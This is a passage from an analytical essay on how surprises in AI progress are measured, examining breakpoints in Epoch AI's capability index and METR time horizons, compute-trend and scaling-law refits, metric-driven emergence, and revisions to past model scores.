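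The April 2024 date for the bend is less convincing than the acceleration itself. Epoch required the two segments to meet at the bend, which ruled out a jump in level. If the record did jump, a bent line can reach the higher level only by turning upwards too early. In Epoch's later data, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, and the line for other models was at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before there were any reasoning models. A jump in September would therefore produce a bend at roughly the date Epoch found.

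Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of eight curves allowed for a jump. It covered four metrics: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, and indices built from mathematics benchmarks and from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. One curve was a single straight line. Another had separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a third could be either a straight line or a line with one breakpoint. The other five bent upwards smoothly.

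Epoch scored the curves on later releases with an expanding window. On the ECI, the window began with the models released up to June 2024 and grew by one model at a time. Epoch recorded the errors at five forecast horizons, from the next model alone to all models released within twelve months, and had chosen six months as the main horizon in advance. This guards against false alarms better than a fit to the whole series, because matching past noise doesn't improve a flexible curve's score. The safeguard is incomplete because Epoch tested repeatedly on the same dozen or so later records. Epoch also already knew that progress had sped up around the time of the first reasoning models when it chose where to divide the data.

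Separate lines did best on every metric except WeirdML. Reasoning models had a one-off jump, then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the smooth curves also did well on individual metrics, so Epoch said it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. It also warned that within a few months developers had begun both to use more computation when models answer and to rely more on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

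On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggested that recent training hadn't focused on such conditions. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real break. The other three metrics rely heavily on programming and mathematics tasks, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the tasks directly. The acceleration may be smaller in other kinds of work.

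### GPT-4's year at the top

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* calls GPT-4 "a genuine outlier at launch". GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024, and the median time at the top is about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's article.

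On the ECI, GPT-4 looks like a jump mainly because progress was slow in the year after it. In Epoch's extended data, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022 and GPT-4 scored 125.8 a year later. That gain of 7.2 points is slightly less than the 8.3 a year that Epoch estimated for the period. Over the next year the record rose by less than one point. After a lasting jump, growth at the estimated rate would have taken the record to about 134 by the time Claude 3 Opus came out, but Opus scored 126.6. Progress over both years averaged only about 4 points a year, and GPT-4 was nine months ahead of that pace. A forecaster in March 2023 couldn't have known that the slow year was coming.

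GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 is uncertain because GPT-3.5's 90% interval runs from 104 to 122, which would put the lead anywhere from about 4 to 22 points. Epoch AI advises caution with all scores from before 2023.

GPT-4 also has a large effect on the estimated acceleration. It is the oldest of the ten models used to fit Epoch's September line for non-reasoning models, and it came almost a year before the next one, which gives it a leverage of 0.68. The table shows the results without GPT-4.

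| Estimate from Epoch's September data | With GPT-4 | Without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for non-reasoning models, points a year | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Rate for reasoning models, points a year | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Slope ratio | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Jump in September 2024, points | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Chow test at o1-mini (F) | 53 | 7 |

Removing GPT-4 eliminates most of the change in rate but barely affects the jump. GPT-4 belongs in the data, since it was the best model available and the slow year after it did happen. But a forecaster who treats 2023 as an unusual pause would conclude that reasoning models brought a jump and only slightly faster growth, while one who treats it as normal would conclude that the rate more than doubled. The ECI has too few models from before 2024 to show which is right. The F statistic of 7 is still above the fixed-date threshold of 3.8, though a threshold that accounted for searching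 over dates would be higher.

Other slope ratios can be just as sensitive. One for Anthropic's models, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analysis choices, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### Four curves through METR's data

Epoch found that METR's time horizons favour a break over a single line. A reanalysis of METR's newer data, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, was less conclusive about the shape of the trend. It replaces METR's two steps with one Bayesian model that jointly estimates each task's difficulty, each AI model's ability and how ability grows over time, and that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The reanalysis tried four shapes for the growth of ability: a straight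 line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off.

All four fitted about equally well, with very similar scores for predicting held-out results. Their forecasts were much further apart:

| Curve | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
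| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

These dates are for 50% success. The reanalysis also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. The data barely moved the estimate of that date from the initial assumption, so they contained almost no information about it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The reanalysis mainly used the newer version of METR's data, which starts at about the time the trend changed, and a break can't be detected without enough results from before it. In a reply, someone at METR pointed out that the data went back to 2019 and guessed that a straight line and a slightly upward-curving power law would fit the whole period best. A refit that included the older models showed a visible kink that a single smooth curve did not fit well, but the four shapes still scored about equally. The reanalysis never tested a line with a breakpoint, because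 each run took so long.

The tests also differ. The reanalysis scored each curve by leaving out one result at a time, which mostly tests how well the curve describes models already in the data. Epoch withheld all later models, which is closer to a forecaster's situation. Curves that fit past results similarly can score equally well on the first test and still give forecasts that differ by years. A smooth upward curve can often fit the data about as well as a break, especially in a short series, which makes a jump harder to identify.

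### The faster rate becomes the baseline

A breakpoint records a surprise well in one respect. It dates the end of the old trend, and the slopes before and after it show how much the growth rate changed. Adding breakpoints can also reveal jumps that a single line hides. AI Impacts found no jumps equal to ten years of progress in land speed records when it used one straight line, but it found four, of 12 to 25 years, when it divided the same records into several linear trends.

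Forecasters compare all progress after a breakpoint with the new rate. In 1987 a new material raised the highest known superconducting temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the previous rate of 0.41 kelvin a year. The rate then rose to 5.7 kelvin a year. At the new rate, the same jump equals only about ten years of progress, so a second jump of that size would barely have qualified as a substantial discontinuity.

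Epoch's treatment of the ECI shows the same effect on a smaller scale. By September 2026, Epoch AI described progress since the first reasoning models as linear, at 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174. Epoch's September line had projected 167.9 for that date, with a 90% interval from 164.4 to 173.9, so the score was about 6 points above the projection and at the upper edge of the interval. The line for non-reasoning models, extended to the same day, reaches only 146, almost 28 points below Fable 5.2's score. Most of that gap counted as normal progress once Epoch adopted the faster line.

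Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Fable 5.2 was above the "pre-Astra trend" for reasoning models. That trend predates the release of GPT-6 Astra, the previous record-holder at 169, so Astra's score did not raise the line used to judge Fable 5.2. Excluding it matters because Astra may itself have been above the trend. Epoch added Astra after the September analysis, when the projection was between about 165 and 168. Against that projection, 169 would have been a small surprise, but the 166 that Lee gave in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* would have been unremarkable.

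Adding Fable 5.2 to the September fit would absorb about a third of its surprise and raise the slope from 14.2 to 15.6 points a year. Epoch could instead add another breakpoint in the autumn of 2026, but the new slope would then be estimated from Astra and Fable 5.2 alone. Bogaart and colleagues did neither in their report and called Fable 5.2's score "just one data point". A single score at the edge of the interval could be an outlier, a lasting jump or the start of faster growth, and it will take several more record-setting models to find out which.

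## Surprises in training compute and scaling laws

Before later models are released, a forecaster can use a surprising model's training compute to help explain its score. A model far above trend for its release date may be on trend for its compute. But forecasters also refit compute trends and scaling laws, so the explanation is only as reliable as those fits.

### Splitting a surprise in two

Call a model's training compute F and the usual compute for its release date F₀. If a tenfold increase in compute adds k points to the score, then

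date surprise = k × log₁₀(F / F₀) + compute surprise

The date surprise is the gap from the calendar trend. The compute surprise is the part of that gap that remains after allowing for the extra compute. It could come from better algorithms, better data or measurement error.

Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that a tenfold increase in compute is worth eight to nine months of progress. If that proportion still holds at 14 ECI points a year, k, the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute, is about 10. If a model uses three times the usual compute and scores 6 points above the calendar trend, it is about five months ahead of that trend. Since log₁₀ 3 is 0.48, the extra compute accounts for 4.8 of those points. The remaining 1.2 points are worth about one month of progress.

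The split is sensitive to both inputs. If k were 6, compute would explain less than half of the surprise. With k at 10, a twofold error in F moves 3 points from one part to the other.

Fitting scores to date and compute together doesn't necessarily solve this. If every earlier model used exactly the usual compute for its date, the new model is the only evidence of what extra compute does. The new model then has a leverage of 1, and the fit attributes the whole surprise to compute, whatever the real cause. Actual models vary enough in compute to bring the leverage below 1, but it's safer to estimate k from models that share a training recipe, as Ho and colleagues did.

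A model can also be a large surprise without using more compute. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted the best score on MMLU, an exam-like test covering 57 subjects. Their average forecast was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.6%. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, trained with the same compute, had scored 60.0%. Chinchilla was 10.5 points above the June 2022 forecast, and 7.6 of those points came from using the same compute to train a model a quarter of Gopher's size on more than four times as much text.

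### How AlphaGo Zero bent the compute trend

The split also requires an estimate of the usual compute, and forecasters have revised that trend several times. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as *AI and Compute*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. (OpenAI first published 3.5 months, which AI Impacts quotes.) The sample was 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. OpenAI aimed to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of two or three.

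OpenAI kept AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system from October 2017, in the data for its compute trend. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet did in 2012, which is about 18 doublings in 61 months. Those two systems alone give a doubling time of 3.4 months, the same as the published trend.

The trend soon failed. Had it continued, the largest model of May 2020 would have used more than 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 1.5 times as much.

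Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, refitted the trend to 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and every six months afterwards. They fitted the largest models since late 2015 with a separate trend, which started at least a hundred times higher and doubled every ten months. To classify the models, they compared the logarithm of each system's compute with the average for systems published around the same time. They counted systems at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average as large-scale and dropped those more than 2 standard deviations below it. They had first picked both groups by eye and then chosen thresholds to match.

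Sevilla and colleagues thought OpenAI's rate was too high because it mixed the two groups. In their own data for 2012 to 2017, training compute doubled every 3.7 months across all 31 systems, but every 4.5 months without the seven large-scale ones. They weren't confident in the division, and suggested that there might instead be a single trend that had slowed down.

AlphaGo Zero, a high point in both analyses, made OpenAI's trend line steeper because it came at the end of the data, but made Sevilla and colleagues' line for the large-scale era flatter because it came near the start. Sevilla and colleagues also fitted a line to record-setting models alone. Leaving out AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master shortened that line's doubling time since 2016 from 8.5 to 7.5 months. It also increased the number of records from seven to nine, because later models no longer had to beat the AlphaGo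 systems.

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 systems released since 2010. Training compute grew 4.1-fold a year among notable models. To measure the frontier, Epoch dropped the old threshold and counted models that were among the ten largest at release. Their training compute grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period and 4.2-fold a year after a slowdown around 2018.

Epoch AI left both AlphaGo systems out of its estimate for the years after 2018 because they spent most of their compute simulating games. Including them lowers the estimated growth after the slowdown to 3.3-fold. It also changes the best-fitting trend from a line that only bends to a line with a jump.

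Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute differ by a factor of more than 200. OpenAI's figures imply about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, while a model table from Epoch AI lists 6.5 × 10²⁰. The sources may have counted the simulated games differently. If the lower figure is right, AlphaGo Zero would hardly be an outlier.

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* in November 2026, is that training compute among the five largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. An Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. AlphaGo Zero no longer affects the estimate because it predates 2020 and isn't a language model.

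The table shows projections from the older rates for Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out in December 2023. Each projection starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations. Epoch estimates that Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Estimate | Sample | Growth per year | AlphaGo Zero | Projection for Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 systems | 11.5× | Included, near the end | 170 × 10²⁵ |
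| Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale | 72 systems since 2010 | 4.3× | On the other line | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale | 16 systems since 2015 | 2.3× | Included, near the start | 0.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at release, since 2018 | 4.2× | Excluded | Already in the data |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Five largest language models, since 2020 | 5× | Outside the sample | Already in the data |

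The separate large-scale trend was less accurate than the trend for ordinary models in projecting Gemini Ultra's training compute, although Gemini Ultra was among the largest models of its time. The large-scale trend's projection was about nine times too low, and OpenAI's was more than thirty times too high.

The acceleration around 2010 is the break that has held up best. Sevilla and colleagues got nearly the same growth rates when they placed the break in 2012, and Epoch still found a marked change around 2010 in its 2024 analysis. Estimates of the rate since then have also been stable, at 4.4-fold a year in Epoch's 2022 data, 4.1-fold in 2024, and 4.4-fold in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* in September 2025. No single system could produce that break, because growth became almost four times as fast and stayed fast across hundreds of models. The large-scale trend depended on 16 models and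 a threshold, and Epoch replaced it once it had more data. The 2018 slowdown has better support, but its date and size depend on the AlphaGo systems and on whether the fitted line is allowed to jump. The September 2025 estimate can't be used to test the 2010 or 2018 break because it starts in 2020.

### What scaling laws did with earlier misfits

Researchers fit scaling laws to dozens or hundreds of training runs, so one result usually shifts the fit less than it would shift a trend plotted against time. But each time researchers refit a law, they still have to deal with the results that the previous version predicted incorrectly.

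In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute reduced it by 11%. The data had a visible lump where the best networks went from one layer to two, and the researchers left one-layer networks out of the fit.

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated where their laws had to fail. Above about 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, the law for compute would predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They conjectured that language models of this type would reach their best possible performance around that point. Developers have since gone far beyond it. xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, according to Epoch AI.

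The contradiction arose because Kaplan and colleagues recommended adding so little data as compute grew. With ten times the compute, they would make a model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. Under that allocation, the loss predicted by Kaplan's data law would fall almost as fast as the loss predicted by the compute law, and most of the contradiction would disappear.

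Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the old law's error mainly on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for lowering it, whatever the length of the run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with more than 900 training runs. They tracked the exponent a in the relation "best model size grows as computeᵃ", and changed one part of Kaplan's set-up at a time:

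| Set-up | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up at the start of training for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

Hoffmann's value was also 0.50, but the correction he and his colleagues proposed accounted for very little of the difference. Their new law fixed the forecast, but they had misidentified the cause of the old error. This can easily happen with trend models too, since a better-fitting line doesn't show why the previous one failed.

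One of Hoffmann's own fits was also wrong. It used the formula

loss = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. The published version implied that a model of Chinchilla's size needed about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit gave about 20, which matches Hoffmann's other two methods and the ratio the team actually used for Chinchilla.

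The original optimiser had stopped too early, and rounding in the published parameters made the fit worse. Stopping early also produced an implausibly narrow confidence interval for a, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. Their own fit left out five runs with unusually high losses and very little data for their model size.

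These corrections affect how surprising a model looks. For Chinchilla, Hoffmann's unrounded formula predicts a loss of 1.92 and the refitted one predicts 1.97. Under the refitted formula, a model would need about ten times Chinchilla's compute to get from 1.97 to 1.92. A model exactly on Hoffmann's curve would therefore seem about ten times more efficient than the refitted formula predicts.

Even a scaling-law fit with no mistakes can leave wide uncertainty. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) applied the standard fitting method to four published sets of training runs, searched for other parameter values that fitted each set at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between curves by factors of 14 to 146. Better optimisation would narrow some of these ranges, but in a synthetic example, two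 curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. The paper recommends reporting the range of all near-optimal fits and provides an algorithm that computes guaranteed bounds for it. A compute surprise inside that range isn't good evidence that anything unusual has happened.

A close fit to existing runs is also weak evidence that a formula will extrapolate well. Hoffmann's formula explains more than 99% of the variation within two large sets of runs, but *Skaling* (2026) finds that its errors grow beyond them and follow a saddle-shaped pattern. *Skaling* adds one parameter that lets the effects of model size and data interact, which cuts the extrapolation errors severalfold. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in the most widely used of Hoffmann's three methods. Hoffmann's practical advice to increase model size and data in equal proportion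 has held up better than the individual fits. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and still supported that advice.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, took a different approach and made breaks part of the law:

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is the performance measure and x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the curve is a series of nearly straight segments with smooth bends between them. Bend i occurs at x = dᵢ and changes the slope by cᵢ, and a smaller fᵢ makes it sharper. With enough segments, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit to past results is weak evidence for it. But in a comparison with four simpler formulas, it gave the best extrapolations on 69% of image-classification tasks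 and 75% of language tasks.

Those tests mostly included data from around a bend. A sharp bend barely affects the results that come before it. With f at 0.1 and c at 1, the bend changes the curve by only 0.01% halfway to dᵢ. A forecaster can't estimate a bend from a change that small, so the formula will usually account for a sharp jump only after it has happened.

### Whether emergent jumps come from the metric

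Some apparent jumps in ability may come only from how researchers score a test. Researchers call an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and the smaller models' results gave no sign of it. Wei, Tay and colleagues popularised the term in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most such jumps come from metrics that give no credit for partly correct answers.

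Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right to solve it. If it gets each step right 60% of the time, independently, it solves 0.6% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. A chart of solved problems stays near zero and then rises steeply, although accuracy per step has improved steadily.

The ECI formula produces the same effect. Scores on a benchmark with slope α rise from 10% to 90% as capability increases by 4.4/α points, which is 55 points for WeirdML and 21 for ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that rise would take almost four years on WeirdML but only a year and a half on ARC-AGI. Progress on ARC-AGI would look far more sudden, even though capability grew at the same rate. Similarly, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that a small gain in ability can raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30.

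The choice of metric doesn't seem to explain every case. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found tasks on which models stay at chance until their loss falls below a threshold, even with metrics that give partial credit. Caballero and colleagues needed a curve with a sharp bend to fit arithmetic results. Performance sometimes gets worse before it improves, which no simple power law can reproduce. Kaplan and colleagues had warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide changes in what models can do.

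The evidence suggests that forecasters can avoid many false surprises by fitting the trend to a measure that changes smoothly, such as accuracy per step, and then converting the forecast into problems solved. But the jump in solved problems is still real to anyone who needs complete solutions, because a program that fails on one wrong line is often no more useful than one with five. Forecasting that jump also requires knowing how many steps the task has and how errors combine, which is rarely clear beforehand.

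### Compute explanations in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line through Anthropic's earlier models, but it is hard to test whether extra compute explains this because outsiders can only guess how much compute the model used. *Over eight months of progress in two* found no reliable estimates of recent models' compute. It quotes a guess of around 10²⁷ operations by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. That is roughly what Epoch's long-run trend predicts for the date. If the guess is right and the industry's trend is the right comparison, extra compute explains none of the surprise.

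However, Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, which might mean that the model is five times larger. If Anthropic trained both models on the same amount of data, Mythos Preview would have needed five times the compute. Compute normally grows about 1.3-fold in two months, so this would be 3.8 times the expected amount. With k at 10, the extra compute would explain 5.8 points, which is the entire surprise. If Anthropic also used five times as much data, as Hoffmann recommends, compute would explain about 13 points, and the model would have done worse than expected for its compute.

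The exact match in the first case is a coincidence. The value of k is rough, Anthropic's index isn't identical to Epoch's, and a high price could reflect scarce computing capacity rather than a large model. The range is still informative, because reasonable guesses about compute can account for anything from none of the surprise to twice its actual size.

Greenblatt's guess and the price may both be right. A run of 10²⁷ operations could be normal for the industry and still be a large increase for Anthropic. Since the 5.8-point surprise is relative to Anthropic's own models, Anthropic's usual compute is the better baseline. Outsiders know even less about Anthropic's usual compute than about the industry's.

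After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It didn't publish the details but shared more of them with external reviewers. This doesn't rule out a larger training run, which the research may have made worthwhile. Todd thinks the most likely explanation is a fluke or an unusually large increase in compute. He points out that such an increase would bring later progress forward, and that Anthropic couldn't keep increasing compute at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend. That fits the compute explanation if Opus 4.7 was a smaller model, but it fits a fluke equally well.

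According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, and reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress. However, in an interview that The News International covered in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both explanations could be true, but they imply different forecasts. The gain from extra compute would last only while Google keeps spending at the higher level, whereas help from AI could make later progress faster. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know how much compute Argon and its predecessors used.

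Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) partly does this by estimating the total computing capacity of five leading developers. A developer's capacity limits the size of its training runs, but the estimates don't show how it divided its chips between one model, other research and serving customers. The usual level of training compute is also uncertain. In July 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI listed was still Grok 4, at half the compute Greenblatt guessed for Mythos Preview. If developers don't disclose their largest runs, the trend for usual training compute depends increasingly on older models and on guesses.

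Without a figure for F, nobody outside the company can show that a compute explanation is wrong, because some value of F accounts for any positive surprise. A surprise of 5.8 points fits an F of 3.8, meaning 3.8 times the usual compute, and a surprise of 10 points fits an F of 10. An estimate of F made after the score is known is especially weak evidence, because the score may have influenced it.

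## When past scores are re-estimated too

The calculations so far have moved the trend line but held the old models' scores fixed. In practice, those scores change too. GPT-5.5 Pro had an ECI of 159.4 in a table Epoch AI compiled around May 2026, 160 in June according to the news site ProPakistani, and 161.7 in Epoch's September data, although the model was the same.

Re-estimating past scores is a second way a surprise can disappear. If the older models' scores rise and the new model's doesn't, the gap between them shrinks even before a trend line is fitted with the new model included. Re-estimation can also enlarge a surprise, which refitting a least-squares line never does.

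### How one fit moves every score

Epoch AI's *FAQ* attributes small shifts in old models' scores to the joint fit behind the ECI. Solving the ECI formula for capability shows how they arise:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Here p is the model's score on one benchmark, and D and α are that benchmark's difficulty and slope. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, like ARC-AGI. An old model that scored 72% has an implied capability of 149.9. A new model's results on other benchmarks put its capability at 160, so it should score about 96% on this one, but it gets only 85%. Refitting can reconcile these results by making the slope flatter. At a slope of 0.15, the old model's 72% implies a capability of 151.7. Its estimate has risen 1.8 points because of another model's result, and the new model's lead has shrunk from 10.1 points to 8.3. In the real index, the old model's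 estimate would move less because it also depends on that model's scores on other benchmarks.

Keeping Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 can also move other models' scores. If new data cut GPT-5's underlying lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 5%, Epoch would have to stretch the scale to keep that lead at 20 points. A model at 160 would move to 161.6, and a trend of 14 points a year would become 14.7. Models far above 150 would move the most. Slope ratios and surprises expressed in months of progress wouldn't change, because the stretch multiplies all slopes and score gaps by the same factor.

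### Epoch's scores in May and September 2026

Two of Epoch's tables, one from around May and the other from 1 September, show how large the revisions can be:

| Model | Around May | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.3 | 147.1 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5 (anchor) | 150.0 | 150.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 153.1 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 155.1 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 156.2 | +0.3 |
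| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.6 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 158.6 | +0.8 |
| Muse Spark | 155.1 | 152.6 | −2.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 161.7 | +2.4 |

The largest changes equal about two months of progress at 14 points a year, which is small for most purposes but as large as many surprises. A line through o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro gives a forecast for GPT-5.5 Pro. With the May scores, the forecast is 158.6 and the surprise is 0.8 points. With the September scores, the forecast is 159.3 and the surprise is 2.4 points. A forecaster would reasonably have called GPT-5.5 Pro on-trend in May and a borderline surprise in September.

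The revisions also changed which models count as records. In the May scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every earlier model when Google released it in February. In the September scores, it was 1.6 points behind GPT-5.3 Codex, released two weeks earlier, so it dropped out of the series that Epoch uses for the trend line. Adding it to the May line leaves GPT-5.5 Pro's surprise at 0.8, but in a shorter series, gaining or losing a record could easily change the surprise.

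The two tables can't show what caused each change. Epoch may have added results for the model itself, or results for other models and benchmarks may have shifted the fit. Benchmark questions can change too. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* describes such a change to Epoch's mathematics benchmark. Epoch has also changed what it counts as a model. In an older dataset, it scored each reasoning setting separately and gave GPT-5 nano 138.8 at its high setting. It later combined the settings into one score per model, and GPT-5 nano had 141.1 in September.

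### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes its own version of the index, the AECI, in the system cards for its new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that the company reruns the whole fit each time, so values don't exactly match those in earlier cards, but that the shifts are well within its error bars.

That is only partly reassuring. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4, about four points either side of its score of 161.3. A four-point shift could create or erase a large surprise. Anthropic calculates these intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, but the set of benchmarks has changed by more than that between cards. Anthropic used 25 evaluations for earlier launches, 11 for Claude Opus 4.8 in May and, if the card's notation means the same thing, 67 for Mythos 5 in June.

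Comparing one model's score across cards is difficult because Anthropic has mostly shown AECI values as dots on a chart. The June card does give a number for Claude Mythos Preview, 158.9 for its highest-scoring snapshot, but the April card showed only a dot. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reads the dots off the April charts and uses them to predict METR's time horizons, by fitting the logarithm of the horizon to the AECI. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* repeats this with the chart in the Opus 4.8 card, where all the values had moved slightly:

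| Predicted from chart-read values | April cards | Opus 4.8 card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, 50% horizon | 18.8 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Mythos Preview, 50% horizon | 40.3 hours | 33.8 hours |
| Mythos Preview, 80% horizon | 5.5 hours | 4.6 hours |

After rescoring, both models' predicted 50% horizons fell by 16% to 18%, but Mythos Preview's remained just over twice as long as Opus 4.7's. The before-and-after comparison is rough because the second analysis also refitted the relation between AECI and time horizon.

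One difference between cards came from a mistake. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in the Mythos Preview card it set the later one to 130 when it should have set the original to 130. It corrected this nine days later in the Opus 4.7 card. The later Sonnet is 4.3 points above the original in Epoch's September data. If Anthropic also fixed GPT-5 at 150, the mistake stretched the scale by about 27%, so a gap of 5 points on the faulty scale would be 3.9 on the corrected one. The mistake would not have changed Anthropic's slope ratios, because it stretched both rates equally.

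### METR's new tasks

METR's past estimates change only when METR changes its tasks or method. In January 2026, it replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with Time Horizon 1.1, which kept the same basic method but expanded the suite from 170 tasks to about 230. For the long-run trend, METR used a hybrid series that combines the new estimates with the original ones for older models.

The doubling time on the hybrid series stayed at 196 days, while the recent part of the trend became faster. METR's update log lists no new models between Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 3 February, so the January speedup in the recent trend must have come from changes to the tasks and from retesting the models. By contrast, the earlier fall in the long-run doubling time, from 212 days to 196, happened under the old version as METR added models during 2025.

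It makes sense that the recent trend moved more, because harder tasks mainly help to separate strong models, which had already passed most of the old suite. Those tasks add little information about a 2019 model that fails anything longer than a few seconds. The hybrid series also keeps the oldest estimates unchanged, which holds the early end of the long-run trend line in place. An unchanged long-run doubling time is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the individual horizons were stable.

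METR revised its estimates again on 3 March, after finding a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted coefficients small. Too strong a penalty makes the curve of success against task length too flat. For a model that passes most tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too high. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 February, was about 14.5 hours. The corrected estimate was 12 hours, although neither the model nor the tasks had changed.

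### When a benchmark runs out of hard tasks

Re-estimating past scores can't recover a jump in capability if the tests were too easy to measure it. The longest task in METR's current suite takes a person 30 hours, and very few take more than 16. METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

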